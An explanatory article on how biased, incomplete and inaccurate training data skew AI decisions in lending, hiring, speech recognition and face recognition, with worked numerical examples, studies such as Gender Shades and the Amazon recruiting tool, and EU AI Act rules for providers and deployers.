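# How biased training data shape AI outputs, and the case for binding rules on AI providers

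## What AI systems learn from data and who supplies them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help banks decide whom to lend to, employers whom to interview and judges whom to release on bail. Programmers build most of these systems with machine learning. They give a computer a large number of past cases, called training data, and a procedure extracts the patterns that best predict an outcome, so the programmers do not write out the rules themselves. The result is a model, a set of numbers used to turn a new case into a prediction.

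If the past cases record unfair treatment, leave people out or contain mistakes, the predictions tend to be skewed too. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum studied bias in computer systems as early as 1996, and papers on the subject began to appear regularly in 2008, according to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning. A policy dispute has also developed over who should have to deal with the problem, in particular whether the companies that build and sell these systems can set their own standards or the law should set them.

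### Training, step by step

A bank that wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan can start with records of past borrowers. Each record, called an example, contains features and a label. The features are facts the bank knew when it lent, such as income, years in the job and postcode. The label, which the bank learned later, is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The model turns the features into a score between 0 and 1, which the bank reads as the chance of repayment.

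During training, the computer scores the past borrowers, compares each score with the label, calculates the average error and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. It repeats these steps until the error stops falling. Engineers also test the model on records they held back from training, because a model can fit the quirks of its training examples without learning patterns that hold for new applicants.

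For example, suppose the bank has 200 past borrowers, 100 from a northern postcode and 100 from a southern one, and postcode is the only feature. Ninety northerners and 70 southerners repaid. Measure error as the square of the difference between score and label, averaged over all 200 people. A model that gives everyone the overall repayment rate, 0.8, has an average error of 0.16. That score is too high for the southerners as a group, so the computer lowers theirs, say to 0.75, and the average error drops to about 0.156. It is too low for the northerners, so the computer raises theirs. The computer keeps adjusting until the scores reach 0.9 for the north and 0.7 for the south, where the average error is 0.15, the lowest possible for any pair of scores.

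The model uses postcode because doing so lowered its error, which is the only test the training procedure applies. Nobody programmed it to treat southerners as worse risks. Southerners might have repaid less often because wages were lower, because a factory closed, or because the bank charged them more interest. The labels would be the same in each case, and so would the model. If the bank then lends only to people who score above 0.8, it turns away every southerner, including the 70 in 100 who would have repaid.

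Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare two patterns found in data. The link between smoking and cancer is knowledge that a model should learn, while the association of girls with pink and boys with blue is a stereotype. A learning algorithm has no general way to tell them apart, because the difference lies in social norms and moral judgements that are not in the data.

Deleting the sensitive trait from the records does not solve this. In a city where people of different races live apart, postcode is a proxy for race. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), gives a less obvious example from lending, in which a model that finds a correlation between creditworthiness and correct capitalisation on the application form may penalise people with dyslexia. In the textbook, Barocas and his co-authors describe a hiring model that uses only college grades and an interview score. It has no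 information about group membership, but it still selects one group more often because the labels (past job performance ratings) were lower for the other group. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether managers marked that group down, the workplace held it back, or the gap opened at school.

A model trained on biased data is not necessarily worse than the loan officer it replaces. In a 2002 study by Gates, Perry and Zorn, automated underwriting of loans was both more accurate and less racially disparate than manual underwriting. People's decisions also follow patterns, and these are harder to inspect than a model's.

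Language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through the same training loop with text in place of loan records. In the first stage, pre-training, the example is typically a stretch of text and the label is the word that comes next. Nobody has to write labels by hand, so developers can use enormous collections of web pages and books. The patterns that lower the error include the ways people write about one another. Machine translation was an early example of the effect. Turkish has a pronoun that does not mark gender, so software translating it into English has to pick "he" or "she". Barocas and his co-authors describe a test with dozens of occupation words, in which the real gender balance of the occupation and the old habit of writing "he" when the gender is unknown together predicted the choice almost perfectly.

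The second stage, post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and the norms its developer has chosen. People write sample answers or rate the model's answers, and further training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. Shrishak (2025), in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report for European data protection authorities, points out that the raters' own biases enter at this stage, even though the pre-training text is unlabelled. Post-training can weaken a pattern in that text, leave it unchanged, or overcorrect it into the opposite bias, so a finished chatbot need not mirror the web.

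### Two meanings of "bias" and three flaws in data

In statistics, bias is systematic error. It skews results in the same direction, whereas random errors cancel out over many cases. This can happen without prejudice or intent to discriminate, as Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) stress in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards agency NIST. In the social sense, bias is an unjustified disadvantage to a group, and either kind of bias can occur without the other.

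The textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan uses Amazon to illustrate both statistical and social bias. If the company's estimated delivery times were always a few hours too early, they would be statistically biased, but no group would necessarily be worse off than another. A 2016 investigation by Bloomberg journalists found that in many US cities, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said that it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency and that race was not an explicit factor. Even if its cost estimates were exactly right, and therefore had no statistical bias, the service would still have followed patterns of racial segregation. Whether that is bias in the social sense depends on whether the disparity is justified, which cannot be determined by measuring error.

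The loan model's scores are also correct on average in both postcodes, so a statistician would call the model unbiased. But a southerner who was refused a loan and would have repaid it still has grounds to object.

Official usage of "bias" varies. The ICO calls unrepresentative samples and faulty measurements "statistical bias" and reserves "societal bias" for data that reflect structural inequality. It is clearer to separate three flaws by what is wrong with the records. Biased data accurately record a world that treated groups unequally. Incomplete data have few or no records of some groups or outcomes. Inaccurate data contain wrong labels or measurements, with more errors for some groups than for others.

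A single loan file can be biased, incomplete and mislabeled. If the bank charged southerners punitive interest, their recorded defaults are real but also a product of the loan terms, so the data are biased. The ICO notes that a lender never observes what happened to the people it refused, so the file is also incomplete. If staff forgot to log late payments by customers they knew socially, some of the labels are wrong.

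The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Shrishak compares a medical dataset that has too few women with heart attacks, where more records of women could help, with résumé screening that relies on proxies for gender, where more records would not. European lawmakers faced the same difficulty when they drafted the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. In a recital of the 2024 text published by the Council of the European Union, they call for data that are representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and they also warn about biases inherent in historical data. That warning was necessary because a complete and correct dataset can still record discrimination.

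Engineering choices can also disadvantage a group, even when the data are sound. Shrishak's examples include what error to minimise, how long to train and how far to compress the model. In one experiment he cites, researchers used a collection of face images with broad coverage, but a privacy-protection technique still reduced the model's accuracy more on darker-skinned faces than on lighter ones.

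### From data supplier to affected person

The bank in the example built its own model, but an organisation that buys one depends on choices other people made. Responsibility then runs along a chain from those who supply the data to those who build the system, those who use it and those who live with the result. The EU AI Act has legal names for the builders and the users. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), and the definitions below follow the consolidated version in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

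A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. For a system, putting it into service under that name or trademark also counts. The definition applies whether or not the provider charges. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software firm sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

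The Act defines neither data suppliers nor affected persons, the two ends of the chain. Its scope includes "affected persons" in the Union, but it does not use the term "data supplier". The closest provision requires providers of high-risk systems (broadly, those used for consequential decisions about people or as safety components) to make written agreements with third parties that supply them with models, tools, services, components or processes. That list does not mention data.

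Language models often involve a second provider. A general-purpose model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Under the Act, a company that builds someone else's model into its own product is a "downstream provider". So one firm may train the model, another may turn it into lending software, and a bank may use the software to assess applicants who have heard of neither firm. Shrishak concludes that bias in the pre-trained model passes down to every application built on it.

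A deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank would become a provider if it turned a general chatbot system into a credit scorer. The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but it must hand over documentation and give technical access unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

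The deployer knows the applicants and the setting, and the Act's recitals call deployers "best placed" to understand how a system will be used. The provider, however, knows or could find out what went into the training data. The ICO therefore advises buyers to ask which demographic groups a model was trained on, what bias the vendor has detected and what fairness tests it has run, and to put similar questions to suppliers of datasets. According to the ICO, a buyer without access to the training data cannot repair it, but can adjust the model's outputs afterwards and, if that is not enough, try to negotiate better terms in the contract.

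### Self-regulation, binding rules and the forms between them

Self-regulation means that companies set their own standards and no public body enforces them. A company might publish fairness principles, test its models against them and decide for itself what to do about a bad result. A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority or a court can enforce with penalties. Much of what governments and industry do lies between the two, so it helps to ask who wrote a requirement, who checks it, and what happens to a company that ignores it.

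Standards are technical documents that describe how to do something properly. Some have no legal force, such as the NIST publication by Schwartz and colleagues, which comes from a government agency but is only voluntary guidance. Others are tied to a statute. Under the AI Act, European standards organisations draft "harmonised standards" at the European Commission's request, and a system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. If the organisations refuse the request, miss the deadline or don't adequately address fundamental rights, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself. A provider that doesn't follow those specifications must show that its own solution is at least as good.

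A code of practice or conduct is a list of commitments that companies sign, sometimes after drafting it with a public authority. Its force depends on the legal consequences of signing, if any. Certification adds an outside examiner. Under the AI Act, these examiners are "notified bodies", which a national authority designates and which must be independent of the provider whose system they assess.

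The Act's rules are binding, but for most of the sensitive uses it lists, including lending and hiring, providers assess their own compliance by "internal control", with no outside check by a notified body, according to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text. Providers of biometric systems may choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, and otherwise need a notified body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

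## Biased data as an accurate record of unequal treatment

If managers turned down good candidates because they were women, an accurate record of their decisions reflects their prejudice as well as their judgement. A model trained to predict those decisions learns both. Researchers often call this historical bias.

### How a hiring model learns from unfair decisions

Suppose an employer's managers hired 60 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 equally qualified women. The employer uses the records of these decisions to train a model to predict from a CV whether the managers would have hired the applicant. If the records include sex, the scores with the lowest error are 60% for men and 30% for women, just as the loan model's scores matched the repayment rate of each postcode.

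The employer then deletes the column and retrains the model. But half of the women's CVs have a feature that none of the men's do, such as membership of a women's football team. The feature has no bearing on the job, and the managers hired 15 of the 50 women with it and 15 of the 50 without it. The model therefore scores the CVs with the feature at 30%. The other 150 CVs belong to 100 men, of whom the managers hired 60, and 50 women, of whom they hired 15. That makes 75 hired out of 150, so the model scores all of these CVs at 50%.

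| Applicants | Number | Hired by managers | Score with sex column | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% |
| Women without the feature | 50 | 15 | 30% | 50% |
| Women with the feature | 50 | 15 | 30% | 30% |

Women now average 40% and men 50%. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 10, and the proxy accounts for all of what remains. Deletion helped only the half of the women without the feature, who gained 20 points because nothing in the data now distinguishes them from men. Women with the feature score the same as before. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 40%, it will interview all of the men and half of the women, the same two-to-one ratio as in the managers' hiring.

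The model uses the football team for the same reason the loan model used postcode. Predicting the overall hiring rate of 45% for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.2475. Using the football team reduces that to 0.24, and using sex would reduce it to 0.225. So a single irrelevant line on half of the women's CVs provides a third of the improvement that the deleted sex column would have provided.

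### Why deleting protected traits is not enough

Leaving protected traits out of a model is called "fairness through unawareness". According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), this reduces explicit bias but not bias that comes through proxies, which matches the example. The ICO expects proxies to be a problem more often in AI systems than in older statistical models, because AI systems can use more features and find complex combinations of them.

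The obvious next step is to delete the proxies as well, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls "suppression". This works completely in the worked example, where the model gives everyone 45% once the football team is removed, but real CVs contain many more proxies.

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, started with 709,000 résumés from eight US technology firms. They paired men with women of similar experience, education and skills, which left 348,000 résumés. After removing names, email addresses, hobbies and words such as "waitress", they trained models to tell the men's résumés from the women's. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random man's résumé as more likely to be a man's than a random woman's. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A simple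 model based on word frequencies reached 0.75, and a more sophisticated language model reached 0.82.

Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted the most revealing words, round by round. After 40,000 deletions the language model did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54. But a second model, which predicted who would get a callback, had begun to lose accuracy once the language model's AUC fell below about 0.7. This drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because accuracy meant agreement with recruiters' past callbacks. If those recruiters favoured men, part of the drop came from reproducing that preference less closely. It is also uncertain how well the deletions worked, because the language model was not retrained after each round, and a retrained one might have used clues that the original did not.

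Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that removing every sign of identity from resumes is infeasible and sometimes inadvisable, because the signs are often inseparable from relevant achievements. For example, captaining a women's team is evidence of leadership as well as of sex.

More recent language models pick up such clues easily. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on CVs for jobs in Singapore. The CVs had no names but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models scored at least 0.92 out of 1 at identifying ethnicity, which they inferred from languages, and at least 0.91 at identifying gender, which they inferred from hobbies and activities. Their hiring choices favoured some groups over others. The CVs used deliberately stereotypical details, so ethnicity and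 gender are probably harder to infer from ordinary ones.

An AI writing tool can add a proxy for gender that the applicant never supplied. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-seekers' profiles, pairing each profile with 40 different names. They removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles, but a simple classifier could still tell whether the name had been a man's or a woman's, with an AUC of 0.90 for résumés by GPT-4o-mini and 0.92 for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Much of the signal came from the choice between near-synonyms. For example, the models used *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, more often for women. Whether the name was Turkish or German left almost no trace.

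Leininger and colleagues point out that a recoverable trait is a precondition for discrimination, not proof of it. If the managers had hired women and men at the same rate, the football team would have been harmless as a proxy, because the model would have gained nothing by using it. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) studied how proxies combine with biased data in seven datasets, covering subjects from income and credit to skin disease. They altered the training data in three ways: they removed members of the disadvantaged group, switched some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable, and made the proxies stronger or weaker. They then tested the models on unaltered data, though those data may have had biases of their own. Removing people led to less discrimination than earlier work had suggested, but unfavourable labels combined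 with proxies could do far more damage. The worked example has both, since the managers' prejudice reduced the number of women hired from 60 to 30, which had the same effect as switching half of the women's favourable labels.

### Checking a model after the trait is gone

Deletion also makes the remaining gap harder to find. The employer can see that some CVs score 30% and others 50%, but it can no longer work out that women average 40%, because it has no record of which applicants are women.

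It might guess that everyone with the football team is a woman and everyone else is a man, which would be right for 150 of the 200 applicants. The managers' record would then show hiring rates of 30% for women and 50% for men, a gap of 20 points instead of the true 30, because the 50 women mistaken for men lower the apparent rate for men. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes the same mixing in audits that infer people's race, and reports that it shrinks the estimated disparities even when most of the guesses are right.

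The guess would mislead the employer about the model in the opposite direction. The employer would measure a 20-point gap in the scores when the true gap is 10, because the guess and the scores depend on the same feature. Equalising scores between the guessed groups would not solve the problem either. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives counterexamples in which a model is fair with respect to the guessed trait but still unfair with respect to the real one. To check the model reliably, the employer needs to know the real trait for at least a sample of applicants, which is why the ICO describes an employer that asks some applicants about their religion to test a CV-scoring system.

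### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case of proxies in hiring is a tool that Amazon built and abandoned. Dastin (2018) reported it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five anonymous sources familiar with the project. Amazon's team began in 2014 and built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models learned to recognise some 50,000 terms in résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men, and the tool rated applicants from one to five stars.

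By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool's ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat the terms it had found as neutral, but other terms could still have biased the ratings. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

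Amazon also abandoned the tool because it often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources described its results as almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

Dastin's account leaves unclear what the models were trained to predict. If they were trained to predict whom Amazon had hired, the case is a large-scale version of the worked example. If they looked for résumés like those already on file, the shortage of women alone could have skewed them, and the data were incomplete as well as biased. Goodman gives the second explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union. She argues that a tool that seeks résumés resembling its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce.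 The same concern applies to the hiring-test company pymetrics, whose models learned from current employees.

### Stereotypes in word embeddings

Ordinary text also records unequal treatment. Before today's chatbots, much language software relied on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of about 300 numbers calculated from the words that appear near it. Each list defines an arrow, and words used in similar contexts have arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar they are.

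*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) measured where the names of occupations fell on a line from "he" to "she" in a word embedding trained on Google News. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were nearest the "she" end, and "maestro" and "skipper" were nearest the "he" end. The positions correlated moderately (0.51) with American crowd workers' ratings of which jobs were stereotypically male or female.

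They also generated 150 analogies based on "she" and "he". Ten workers rated each analogy, and 29 of the analogies (19%) were judged stereotyped by at least half of their raters. The analogies exaggerate the bias because the method could not pair a word with itself, which ruled out "man is to programmer as woman is to programmer".

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), used a test without that problem, adapted from a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words. Their test uses two sets of target words, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, such as career and family terms. Each name's score is its average cosine with the career words minus its average cosine with the family words. The effect size is the difference between the average male and female scores, divided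 by the standard deviation of all the names' scores, and it cannot exceed 2.

Male names were closer than female names to career words, with an effect size of 1.81. European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.50 for flowers compared with insects. In a separate test of 50 US occupations, the strength of each occupation's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women working in it.

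The embedding was therefore an accurate record in two senses. The result for occupations matches labour statistics, while the result for names matches only how people write, not any fact about the people named. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft, explains how the result for names could skew an output. A simple program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words would give a higher score to a review that mentioned an actor with a European American name.

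Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) confirmed the pattern in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, finding widespread gender bias in two standard English embeddings. However, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and others that the association test systematically overestimates bias, so the reported effect sizes may be too large.

Attempts to repair word embeddings had the same problem as deleting the sex column. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from every word that is not gendered by definition, which cut the share of stereotyped analogies from 19% to 6%. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that this mostly hid the bias. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". When a program sorted the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters,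 the clusters matched the words' original gender leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the repair. In Parasurama and Sedoc's résumé experiment, the repaired embedding lowered the AUC only from 0.68 to 0.67.

### Whether an accurate model is at fault

A defender of these models can say that they only reflect the world, and that if an embedding associates nursing with women because most nurses are women, change should start in the labour market. Bolukbasi and colleagues raise this objection to their own work, and they accept that gendered associations could be useful statistics in some applications. They reply that software should at least not amplify the bias, and that reducing it there might help a little to reduce it in society. In their example, a search engine ranks the web pages of two computer science students, which are identical except for the names John and Mary.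 An association between programming and male names would put John's page first. Even if most programmers are men, that is no reason to think Mary's page is a worse match for the search.

A hiring model's accuracy is how closely it matches managers' past decisions, which are not a measure of merit. Because the men and women were equally qualified, scores of 60% for men and 30% for women misrepresent the candidates, even though they predict the managers' decisions well.

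In real life nobody can assume equal qualifications, and the defender may suspect that the women were weaker candidates. The hiring file can't settle that, but an experiment can hold qualifications equal. Caliskan and her colleagues cite one by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. Merit can't explain that difference, and a model trained on those employers' choices would have learned it.

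The reply is weaker when the label records an event, such as whether a borrower repaid, rather than a loan officer's opinion. If southerners defaulted more often because the bank charged them punitive interest, there is still a good answer to the defender, because the model predicts what will happen if the bank keeps charging that rate. If they defaulted because their wages were lower, the model may correctly predict what the bank wants to know. The dispute is then about whether the bank or its applicants should bear the cost of those low wages, which a more accurate model would not resolve.

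## Incomplete data and the groups left out

The hiring file in the worked example listed 100 men and 100 women, but real files are seldom so even. In an example from the ICO, a bank has too few records of women because fewer women applied for loans in the past. Its model gives more weight to what predicts repayment for men, and may score women lower even if the women in the file repaid more often.

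### How a lower average error can hurt a small group

Suppose 95% of the training examples come from group A and 5% from group B. An adjustment to the model cuts A's error by 1 percentage point and raises B's by 15. The average error changes by 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 15 = −0.95 + 0.75 = −0.2 points. Training keeps the adjustment because the average falls. It would keep it for any increase in B's error below 19 points, because A has 19 times as many examples.

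*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule that every training step adjusts the model's parameters to suit each group in proportion to that group's share of the examples.

When a model gives two groups the same score based on their combined average, the error is larger for the smaller group. Suppose 100 past borrowers had a career break, 95 men and 5 women. Most of the men had lost their jobs, and 38 of the 95 men (40%) repaid. Most of the women had been on maternity leave, and 4 of the 5 women (80%) repaid. If the data include the break but not the reason or the borrower's sex, the model scores all 100 at the overall repayment rate of 42%. That is 2 points too high for the men and 38 points too low for the women. A bank that lends only above 50% would then refuse every applicant with a career break, including women who would probably repay.

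Recording the reason for the break could fix this, but it would lower the average squared error only from 0.244 to 0.236, so an engineer who looks only at the average has little reason to do it.

### Too few people, too little variety, missing outcomes

Speech recognition can be less accurate for groups whose languages are scarce in the training data. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's Whisper system, which was trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Only 117,000 of those hours were transcribed speech in the 96 languages other than English. Across the languages tested, the amount of training audio explained 83% of the variation in error rates, with both measured on logarithmic scales. Error rates halved with every 16-fold increase in audio. At that rate, a language with 10 hours of audio would need 160 to halve its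 errors, and one with 10,000 hours would need 160,000.

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from two public collections. They varied the share of women among the training patients (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) and tested each network on men and women separately. The networks did worse on whichever sex was underrepresented in the training data. Even when that sex made up a quarter of the patients, diagnosis for it was significantly less accurate than with an even split.

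A dataset can include a fair number of examples from a group but lack variety among them. Wang and colleagues studied automated marking of answers from the California Science Test. Only 3.76% of the answers from pupils still learning English earned high scores, and these answers made up less than 1% of the whole dataset. Nearly all the examples of good science in such a dataset are therefore written in the style of fluent speakers. A model trained on it can end up scoring style instead of knowledge, and mark down a pupil who understands the science but writes differently. Adding more answers from English learners would help little if nearly all of them had low scores.

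Missing outcomes are harder to deal with, because the organisation's own decisions create the gap. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, grants 600 and sees 540 borrowers repay. The repayment rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 54%, if none of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, to 94%, if all of them would have. Handling another 10,000 applications the same way would leave the range just as wide. The bank could narrow it by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though some of them would default.

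Bail decisions leave the same gap, since nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. The method starts with the defendants whom lenient judges released and removes those a model rates as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares how many of the remaining defendants committed offences or missed court with how many of those the stricter judge released did so. This works if cases are assigned to judges more or less at random. It gives no information about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

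### Face recognition since 2018

The best-known test of a representation gap is *Gender Shades* by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018). It tested how well commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* by Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found that new versions from all three companies had cut the error rate for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points.

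Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. A recognition system turns each photograph into a list of numbers, scores how similar two lists are, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. It can wrongly match two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false negative). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

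In 2019, NIST tested face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. It found much larger gaps between groups in false positives than in false negatives, with false positive rates often differing by a factor of 10 to more than 100. NIST expected smaller gaps from the most accurate algorithms because they made far fewer errors.

Training data are a likely cause, though not the only one. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's running summary of its tests, reports that false positives vary between groups even when the photographs are good, and that too few training images of a group can be the reason. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), who works on these tests at NIST, says that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, while the 2019 study found higher rates for East Asians in general. Chinese developers probably train on more Chinese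 faces, but that is an inference from where the companies are based.

Grother also reports how often a March 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics wrongly matched two different people. For Polish men aged 20 to 35, it did so in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. A developer who added African faces to the training data without checking age and sex could easily miss both groups of women.

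Newer versions have narrowed some of these gaps. The German company Cognitec's software performed worst on West African women aged 65 and over, and its false match rate for them fell from 1.9% in 2018 to 0.5% in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that absolute gaps between groups are often below one percentage point, even where one group's false positive rate is over 100 times another's. Many algorithms correctly match 98–99% of image pairs showing the same person in every group.

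That is reassuring for someone unlocking a phone, which involves a single comparison. A police search compares one photograph with a whole database, so small error rates add up. If each comparison has a false match rate *f* and the database holds *N* people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *f* when that product is small. (Some algorithms are built so that the chance does not grow with the database.) Grother gives the example of a database with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. False matches occur only within each group, at rates of 1 in 100,000 for the smaller group and 1 in 10 million for the larger. A thousand searches for people from each group, none of them in the database, produce about 200 false matches for the smaller group and 8 for the larger.

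The *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, describes tests of the Cognitec facial recognition algorithm, which British police use to search about 19 million custody photographs some 25,000 times a month. When the right person was in the database, the algorithm found them in over 99% of searches. But the ministry conceded that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances".

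The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, ran those tests. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, false positives were especially common for Black women, and the rates apply at a lower match setting. The rates therefore don't describe every police search.

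The ministry has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on it, the algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between groups. The technology can therefore avoid this kind of gap, but closing it in practice also depends on police adopting the new algorithm and choosing the right setting. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had earlier pressed successfully to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

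### Wrongful arrests

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors, as of March 2026. The true number may be higher, because a suspect who never learns that police ran a search cannot report it. An error rate cannot be calculated from this count without the number of searches.

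Police held one of the nine, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking after the software wrongly matched her to the suspect. She was eight months pregnant and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not, so a basic check by the police would have cleared her.

Such searches normally produce wrong candidates. Grother distinguishes systems that report only matches scoring above a threshold from investigative searches, which can return the closest faces in the database however weak the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the database, everyone the search returns is innocent. McConvey (2026) reports in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that police in Jacksonville, Florida, nevertheless treated candidates as grounds for arrest.

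The British rules require a trained operator and an investigating officer to check every match and look for other evidence, but police do not always do this. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's coverage of a November 2026 police inspectorate report. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match is only a lead, and that officers relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases. Some users uploaded blurred photographs or pictures with several faces. The algorithm was also still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, almost a year after the ministry announced a replacement. A UK Parliament committee had already asked whether police outside the pilot were still using the old algorithm, and cited alleged wrongful arrests of minority men, including one after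 the laboratory's report.

Better checks would protect suspects of every group, while a more even algorithm would stop careless checks from falling mainly on minorities. Such an algorithm would still not equalise the risk, because the number of false matches in Grother's calculation also depends on whom police search for and whose photographs they keep.

### Collecting, reweighting and moving the threshold

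When the only problem is that there is too little data about a group, collecting more is the best remedy. The ICO notes that this can raise accuracy for the small group without lowering it for anyone else, and the Whisper results suggest that an extra hour of training audio helps most where there is the least audio. But collecting more data reduces the privacy of people in the group the system already serves badly, and the ICO expects an organisation to show that the extra data help them.

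Wang and colleagues tried to avoid that cost with synthetic examples. A language model took the scientific content of high-scoring answers by fluent speakers and rewrote it in the style of real answers by English learners, and a second model discarded rewrites that did not look authentic. Training on the rest reduced the under-marking of strong English learners about as much as extra real answers did, without making overall scoring noticeably worse. The method depends on separating what a pupil knows from how the pupil writes, which is easier to defend for a short science answer than for an essay.

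Reweighting counts some of the existing records more heavily. The bank could count each of its five women 19 times, so that women and men with career breaks carry equal weight. The best single score then becomes 60%, halfway between the two repayment rates.

| Training method | Score for men | Score for women | Squared error, men | Squared error, women | Squared error, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
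| Every record counts once | 42% | 42% | 0.240 | 0.304 | 0.244 |
| Each woman counts 19 times | 60% | 60% | 0.280 | 0.200 | 0.276 |
| Separate scores for men and women | 40% | 80% | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.236 |

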